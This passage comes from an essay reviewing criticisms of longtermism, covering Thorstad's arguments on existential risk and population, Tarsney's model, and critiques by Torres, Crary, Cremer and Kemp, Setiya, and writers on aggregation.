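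These two corrections largely repeat the first paper's argument and depend on the same assumption. If risk falls to almost nothing after this century, Bostrom's multiplication is roughly right. So Chappell's reply applies here too.

The third mistake, neglecting population dynamics, is more independent of the others. Longtermists often estimate how many people a region could support, whereas demographers estimate how many will be born. Global fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even with no extinction risk. *What We Owe the Future* suggests a figure more than a million times larger.

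The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden make a related case in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models* (2025). Citing their work, Thorstad explains that if the future population will be small anyway, a war or famine that permanently lowers it may do damage within one or two orders of magnitude of that done by extinction.

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked effective altruists how they answer Thorstad. Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility is unlikely to last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad had already argued that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children do not reliably inherit their parents' norms.

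Greenblatt's other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that human birth rates may be a poor guide to the eventual population. Some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and no clear group opposes this. Thorstad accepts part of this reply. He agrees that digital populations designed to expand would be more likely than humans to fill the available space, and leaves readers to decide what to conclude.

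Fast expansion into space would also weaken the constant-risk argument. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a settled Solar System could support 10<sup>19</sup> lives per century, over 100 times the break-even figure for the asteroid search. If humanity settled it within two or three centuries, even a short-lived civilisation would be valuable enough to justify the search. Thorstad's argument is much stronger if settlement takes millennia, because at a 20% risk per century humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries.

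### Tarsney's model

Christian Tarsney examined these questions more systematically in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity does survive, it then expands through space at a tenth of the speed of light until it goes extinct.

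According to Thorstad, the longtermist option is better in Tarsney's model if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumes that settlers need a thousand years to develop each new planet before moving on, which slows expansion to five light years per millennium. Under this assumption, the longtermist option is better only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century.

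The result is so sensitive to risk because the settled volume grows with the cube of time. A tenfold lower risk makes the future roughly 10,000 times more valuable. If someone gives that lower risk 1% credence, it contributes about 100 times as much to the expected value as the other 99% does.

Tarsney includes this kind of uncertainty and concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, though on some plausible views of the world the result depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. His work is therefore a good answer to Thorstad's calculations for someone who accepts fanaticism, which means letting such probabilities decide what to do. For everyone else, it is a good answer only if the result doesn't depend on them.

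### How many decisions are affected?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how many decisions have a best option whose expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of every alternative. He thinks few do, for three reasons.

One of Thorstad's objections is rapid diminution, the claim that the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. Researchers have found surprisingly few lasting effects, even from huge historical events. The populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war levels by the mid-1950s, and heavily bombed parts of Vietnam were no poorer than other areas decades later.

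Thorstad also thinks good and bad effects often cancel out. Forecasters have a mixed record over 20 or 30 years and hardly any record over centuries. He gives OpenAI as an example of how efforts to reduce risk can go wrong. Effective altruists invested at least $30 million in the company, hoping to make it more careful. They lost their influence on its board in late 2023 and may have helped to build the systems they feared.

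Finally, people can choose only among options they are aware of. There may be some group of seventeen children whose treatment for blindness on particular days would change history for the better, but no donor could identify them.

Thorstad accepts that none of this counts much against the early US search for large asteroids. Philip Trammell, the GPI economist who studied patient giving, used this concession against him in a May 2025 comment under Mathers's post. He argued that anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to asteroid monitoring. If that does more than twice as much good in the long term as the best GiveWell charity does in the short term, longtermism is true of every such decision, however many other projects have unpredictable effects. Trammell also questioned the evidence from Hiroshima, because a city that has recovered its old population may still be ten years behind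 where it would otherwise have been.

Karthik Tadepalli asked why longtermists do not give their money to asteroid monitoring. They mostly fund work on AI, and Tadepalli thought it evasive to defend that work with an example backed by much better evidence. Trammell answered that most longtermists think other projects are even better, and that the asteroid case is deliberately cautious. He said he was claiming only that Greaves and MacAskill had rebutted Thorstad's paper before Thorstad wrote it, and was not defending AI work or even longtermism.

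Trammell is right about the logic of the third paper. Thorstad acknowledges that his own definition allows a single good enough option to settle a decision. But the asteroid figures assume far more than 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, an assumption Thorstad disputes in his other two papers. In *The scope of longtermism* he accepts the large numbers only for the sake of argument. Tadepalli's point also stands as a criticism of practice, because a sound argument for watching asteroids is not evidence that an AI safety grant will do more good than harm.

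### Running out of zeros

In December 2025, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argued in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that the objections are too small to defeat the case for longtermism. The blogger gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10<sup>52</sup> happy people, which makes 10<sup>48</sup> in expectation. Lowering extinction risk by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would then create 10<sup>28</sup> expected lives. If there is a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first, the result falls by a factor of 100. If there is also only a 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe, it falls by another factor of 100, to 10<sup>24</sup> lives.

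This is a fair reply to papers that accept expected value, but it relies very heavily on fanaticism. The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and he sets his threshold at 5 × 10<sup>-16</sup>, far above one in 10<sup>20</sup>. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog also pointed out that the argument has acquired new premises. It now depends on dangerous technology that can also eliminate every other danger, and many donors who accepted the simpler case may not believe that.

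Thorstad answers that longtermists cannot keep making the same reply. Each time they concede that a favourable assumption has only a small probability, they give up some orders of magnitude of expected value, and he argues that eventually they will have none left. He calls his strategy "shedding zeroes." In an interview, quoted by its host under Mathers's post, he imagined longtermists losing eight orders of magnitude over population and nine over the time of perils.

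In Greaves and MacAskill's main estimates, asteroid search beats bednets by about seven orders of magnitude, and AI safety beats them by about thirteen. Thorstad's two discounts total seventeen, enough to erase both advantages. But Thorstad offered his figures as an illustration, and the discounts multiply only if they are independent. If powerful AI would probably bring both lasting safety and an enormous population, a longtermist who has already discounted for one should not apply the full discount for the other.

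Lowering the estimated value of longtermist projects by orders of magnitude weakens the case for longtermism in ways that expected value does not capture. If a project's success depends on many unlikely assumptions, its probability of success may fall below a threshold like Monton's. Greaves and MacAskill's argument from what is best to what people ought to do also requires very high stakes, so it would not hold if longtermist projects were only slightly better than bednets.

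Thorstad plans to combine his objections in a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which was still a manuscript in December 2025. He told Into AI Safety that he distrusts criticisms that claim to find one fatal flaw, and that the book will end by arguing for a short- or medium-term alternative.

### What the blog adds

Thorstad describes academic papers as his main work and the blog as outreach. On the blog he examines claims that the papers mostly take for granted, such as longtermists' high estimates of existential risk. He also criticises effective altruists for relying on work that hasn't been peer reviewed and for doing less cost-effectiveness analysis than they used to.

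One of the blog's charges is "regression to the inscrutable", a tendency to rest the case on risks that are hard for outsiders to check. This matters for Ord's estimates because nearly all of his one-in-six total risk for this century comes chiefly from AI and engineered pandemics. He puts the risk from climate change at one in 1,000 and natural risks at one in 10,000. A commenter under Mathers's post asked organisations that still justify AI work on longtermist grounds to publish their models, including how long the time of perils lasts and how much a given policy would reduce the risk.

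Thorstad's blog is in some tension with his papers. In his simple model, convincing a pessimist that the risk per century was 0.2% instead of 20% would make survival, and each percentage point of risk removed, 100 times more valuable. He replies in *The scope of longtermism* that low risks also make impending catastrophes harder to identify and prevent. That is plausible for many projects, but it has to be shown for each one. It is least convincing for asteroids, where the risk is tiny but astronomers can still find most of the dangerous objects.

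## What do Émile Torres and academic critics object to?

Thorstad mostly grants GPI's moral assumptions and disputes its numbers. Other critics reject those assumptions, or fear how rich and powerful people will use the argument, whether or not it is sound.

The best-known of these critics is the writer and philosopher Émile P. Torres, who used to defend longtermism. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls being a "true believer" who spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute and published dozens of articles promoting the view. By the end of 2019, Torres had come to think longtermism was bad philosophy that people could use to justify extreme acts.

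Torres made their case in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, and in two 2021 essays. Torres said online that the book's target was "Bostromism", the moral claims in Nick Bostrom's work. Torres thinks it combines the total view with transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people outgrow human biology. Torres later named Ord, Greaves and MacAskill as targets too, but still drew much of the evidence from Bostrom, who did not work at GPI.

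### An excuse for harm today

Torres's most serious charge is that longtermism makes present suffering look trivial beside a vast future, and so gives people an excuse to ignore it or even cause it. In *Against longtermism*, in the magazine Aeon, Torres imagines a climate disaster that cuts the human population by 75% for two thousand years, and writes that on the longtermist view this would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two.

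The comparison fairly represents the total view. At ten billion lives per century, the disaster would mean about 150 billion fewer lives. That is 0.15% of the 10<sup>14</sup> future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, and a far smaller share of their main estimate.

The most shocking quotations come from Bostrom, who called the world wars "mere ripples" in the big picture and the collapse of civilisation a "small misstep for mankind". In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, accused Torres of selective quotation. She points out that right after the "misstep" remark, Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. She adds that ranking extinction as worse does not make other disasters matter less. She is right that the ranking does not change how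 bad those disasters are, but a donor with a fixed budget has to choose by relative importance, which favours preventing extinction over preventing smaller disasters.

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), published in Current Affairs, Torres also uses evidence from GPI, quoting Greaves and MacAskill as writing that one can often "simply ignore" an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that sentence in the 2019 version of their strong longtermism paper and removed it in the 2021 revision. Torres also quotes a calculation that is harder for them to disavow, because it is in the revised version. According to this calculation, if 10<sup>14</sup> lives are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill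 facing two buttons, one for each option, and having to flip a coin to choose between them.

On the total view, the two options are equally good, setting aside the survivors' grief. But Greaves and MacAskill distinguish what is best from what one ought to do, so someone who accepts their account of value could still feel a stronger duty to the million living people.

The same distinction matters for Torres's claim that longtermism could justify mass killing. Torres borrows an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which a government considers destroying Germany with nuclear weapons because someone there has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world. With 10<sup>24</sup> future lives at stake, removing that risk would save an expected 10<sup>18</sup> lives, far more than the population of Germany. The charge of atrocity doesn't apply to GPI's paper, because Greaves and MacAskill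 argue for a duty only where no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. The charge of neglect does apply, because that condition doesn't protect people whom a donor merely fails to help, such as children who go without bednets.

Torres could answer that politicians will act on the large numbers and forget the prohibitions. Torres supports this prediction about behaviour mainly with thought experiments and Bostrom's discussions of pre-emptive force and global surveillance.

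### Does it all rest on the total view?

Torres thinks longtermism depends mostly on the total view. Balwit replies that Torres leaves out the qualifications. Bostrom's line that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" begins with "for standard utilitarians", which Torres omitted. Balwit says Torres does the same with Greaves and MacAskill, who start from the total view and then ask what follows without it.

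In a reply, *A Harmful Idea*, Torres does not dispute the omission. They say they are criticising the view that Bostrom sets out, whether or not he holds it, and that most of Greaves and MacAskill's paper depends on the total view. Torres is closer to the truth about the extinction examples, which lose most of their force without the total view or something like it. Balwit is right that the paper can still use its argument about AI for readers who reject that view.

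Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought many of Torres's criticisms worked against Bostrom but were weak against later authors. He argued that Ord also appeals to virtue and to what we owe past generations, and that longtermists need not hope for simulated minds or settlements in space. This defence works better for Ord than for GPI, because Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> lives depends on either expansion into space or digital minds, and their asteroid example relies on a very small probability.

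Torres has another objection to the arithmetic, which does not depend on the total view being false. Some physicists have speculated that our descendants could escape the death of this universe by tunnelling into another. If there is any chance of this, Torres says, the expected number of future people is infinite. Every project that improves humanity's chances of survival would then have infinite expected value, so expected value could not be used to rank AI safety above asteroid detection. This is a problem for expected value reasoning, but it gives no reason to prefer bednets, since they might also slightly change humanity's chances.

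### Rich backers and silenced critics

Torres argues that longtermism is popular with the wealthy because it gives them an excuse not to worry much about poverty or climate change, and lets them feel like better people for attending to grander problems. The examples in the Current Affairs essay include Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both donors to the Future of Humanity Institute. These examples have little bearing on GPI because its main funder was Open Philanthropy, though that money also came from a technology billionaire, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

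The essay's main textual evidence for a bias towards the rich is Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more. Balwit answers that other things are not equal, because money goes further in poor countries, and that Beckstead was giving thousands of dollars to poverty charities while living on about $20,000 a year as a student. Torres replies that a theory is flawed if only practical circumstances stop it from favouring the rich.

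Beckstead's thesis predates GPI, but Torres tries to link Greaves to the same view. They quote a 2020 interview in which she said there was a clear place for giving to the global poor, but that longtermism suggests "something else may be better still." Her remark is about which causes to support. It does not rank lives in rich countries above lives in poor ones, and Torres is wrong to present it as an endorsement of his claim.

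Torres's recent writing is mostly about the effective altruism movement. In December 2025 they published a long article calling it a dangerous cult. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) warns that the AI company Anthropic's stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. In their newsletter, Torres also attacks MacAskill's dealings with Sam Bankman-Fried and Musk, and the purchase of a mansion in Oxfordshire by Effective Ventures, the umbrella body for several effective altruist organisations. If these criticisms are fair, they are a reason to be careful about who spends the money, but they do not affect whether the far future matters more than the present.

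The charge that money discourages criticism is more directly about research. Torres says that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects with Torres under pressure from longtermists, and that researchers who privately find longtermism atrocious stay quiet to protect their funding. Torres cites the $46.1 billion committed to effective altruism as a sum no critic can compete with. That figure was an estimate of pledges to the whole movement, including its work on poverty and animals. MacAskill put the total at $30 billion in May 2022.

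GPI's record is evidence against the strongest form of the charge. The institute, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, employed Thorstad, published his attacks on longtermism in its working paper series, and made him a co-editor of its main book on the subject.

But Thorstad is not quite the kind of critic Torres had in mind. In their rejoinder, Torres allows that there is "room to debate within the general framework" and says the trouble starts when someone questions the framework itself. Thorstad's two quantitative papers stay within it. One appointment also can't show how many people at other institutes decided against writing criticism. Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported pressure against doing so when they released their own critique in December 2021. Cremer wrote that senior scholars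 had privately warned them that criticising central figures could cost them funding. Cremer and Kemp have a grievance, but their testimony comes from inside the field and agrees with what Torres reports.

### Can an abstract method see injustice?

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, considers the FTX fraud a side issue. She thinks longtermism would be corrupt even if all its supporters obeyed the law, because its moral outlook protects the economic system in which its donors grew rich. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) cites GPI's strong longtermism paper and says her argument applies equally to the weaker view in MacAskill's book.

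Crary objects to judging outcomes from what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe," from which wellbeing looks like something one can measure and add up across countries, species and centuries. She argues that nobody can recognise injustice this way, because understanding why a group is poor or in danger requires knowing the history and institutions that keep it there. Those institutions often work by hiding the suffering they cause, so a method that ignores them may help them survive.

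Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have replied that nothing in principle prevents effective altruism from assessing social movements or using qualitative evidence. Crary answers that its abstract method rules this out. *What We Owe the Future* suggests she goes too far, because MacAskill was able to use detailed history in his argument about the abolition of slavery. His need for that history does support Crary's view of what kind of knowledge is required.

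Crary is more persuasive about practice. She notes that MacAskill and Ord's discussions of climate change concentrate on clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements, all of which leave existing economic arrangements in place. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but he advises readers to donate to effective non-profits. Greaves and MacAskill's examples have the same bias. They include asteroid surveys and bednets, which have a price and a measurable output, unlike a campaign for land reform.

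Crary also rejects Singer's more moderate position. Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, would keep its focus on present suffering. He argues that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people out of poverty is about as likely as anything else to improve the future, and if it isn't, the help will have done good anyway. Crary replies that effective altruism without the emphasis on extinction would still overlook unjust structures.

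People with limited resources have to compare unlike things, which is a problem for Crary's argument. A government must choose between flood defences and vaccines, and Crary makes such a comparison herself when she objects to putting rogue AI ahead of climate change. She can reasonably say that history and justice belong in the comparison. It is much harder to show that nobody should compare at all, or that whether more happy people would make the world better is an "empty" question. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction needs some answer to that question.

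### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* is about who gets to make such decisions. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, the total view and strong longtermism, dominates the study of existential risk. Few people hold all three views. Yet the usual definition of existential risk includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a researcher has to decide what humanity ought to become before deciding what counts as a risk. Under that definition, a future in which people live contentedly on Earth but never develop further could count as a catastrophe.

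Cremer and Kemp also worry that talk of extinction can lead governments to take dangerous emergency measures. They recommend studying how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, recruiting a more diverse group of researchers, and giving the public more say over policy. Crary similarly objects that tax exemptions for large foundations let wealthy donors, with little accountability, direct money that voters could otherwise have controlled.

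A philosopher can fairly reply that votes do not settle whether a moral argument is sound. GPI's papers offered arguments that others could accept or reject, and unpopular moral views have sometimes turned out to be right. But this reply does not justify a government acting on the conclusion, as Carl Shulman and GPI's Elliott Thornley concede in *Essays on Longtermism*. They say strong longtermism would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which democratic governments could not impose. They recommend that longtermists ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, and expect such a policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one would. If they are right, longtermists can accept much of what Cremer and Kemp say about policy without giving up their view of what is best.

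### Is it good to create happy people?

MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya reviewed *What We Owe the Future* for the Boston Review in August 2022. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, he questions MacAskill's claim that adding happy people makes the world better. Many people instead share what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to create more happy people. Crary calls Setiya's review one of the best critiques so far, but not critical enough, because Setiya treats longtermism as a set of ideas and ignores its material effects. That narrower focus is an advantage when judging GPI's arguments.

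Torres makes the same objection with a thought experiment. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If the lost wellbeing is the same, the total view counts the two outcomes as equally bad, but Torres thinks only Joey does anything terrible. Torres agrees with longtermists that people matter equally whenever they live, but denies that there is any reason to bring future people into existence.

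Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth has become sterile. She thinks that, beyond the sadness of would-be parents, it would be a further loss if nobody were left to listen to music or laugh at a joke. Torres sees no further loss, because people who never exist cannot miss anything.

MacAskill also gives a more formal reply, from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or a child with an even better life. If adding a happy child leaves the world exactly as good as before, having either child is exactly as good as having none. The two outcomes with a child must then be equally good, which is false because one child has a better life.

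Defenders of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that a world with the extra child and a world without are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. But this creates another problem, which Broome also pointed out. Suppose a policy makes existing people slightly worse off and adds a happy person. The result may then be incomparable with doing nothing, rather than worse, so a supposedly neutral addition has cancelled a real loss.

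Neutrality is thus defensible but, like the total view, has an awkward consequence. If it is true, the strong longtermism paper's estimates of the value of preventing extinction fall sharply, though MacAskill's case for improving the values of future societies is weakened less.

Greaves and Ord offer longtermists another reply in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017). They suggest weighting each theory's verdict by how likely one thinks the theory is to be true. When enough lives are at stake, the total view dominates even for people who mostly disbelieve it. For someone who gives the total view 1% credence and neutrality 99%, the value of the asteroid search would fall from 280,000 lives per $100 to 2,800, which is still over 100,000 times as many as bednets save. But this method requires a common scale for comparing the stakes across rival moral theories, and it lets a theory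 that the person thinks is almost certainly false decide what to do. Anyone who rejects fanaticism about tiny probabilities also has reason to be wary of this method.

### Should small benefits add up?

Some of the sharpest moral objections appeared in GPI's own working paper series. Karri Heikkinen's *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022) and Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) both start from the idea that a large number of tiny claims cannot outweigh one serious claim. On such views, one compares what is at stake person by person.

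The asteroid search costs $1.2 billion and gives each future person at most a one-in-300-billion better chance of existing. The same money spent on bednets would save about 300,000 lives. If 100 million children shared the benefit, each one's risk of dying would fall by three in 1,000, about 900 million times the change in each future person's chance of existing. On a strict version of these views, it doesn't matter that future people greatly outnumber the children.

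Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with voting and just wars shows that most people do accept some duties of this kind. For example, a flood barrier that lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for ten million people saves ten lives a year. Someone who refused to add up those benefits might prefer to spare a single person a one-in-1,000 risk, which seems plainly wrong. More moderate views let small claims add up when they are close enough in size to competing claims. Heikkinen argues that these views also conflict with strong longtermism, and that its supporters would do better to attack them than to look for a compromise.

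In *Staking Our Future* (2019), Andreas Mogensen had already questioned whether the value of a better future creates a duty to bring it about. Large changes to the future also change who will be born. If we choose the worse of two policies today, the people alive in 500 years cannot complain that it harmed them, because under the better policy a different, happier population would have existed instead. Mogensen accepts that the happier future may still be better, but denies that high stakes alone create an obligation that overrides people's ordinary freedom to pursue their own projects.
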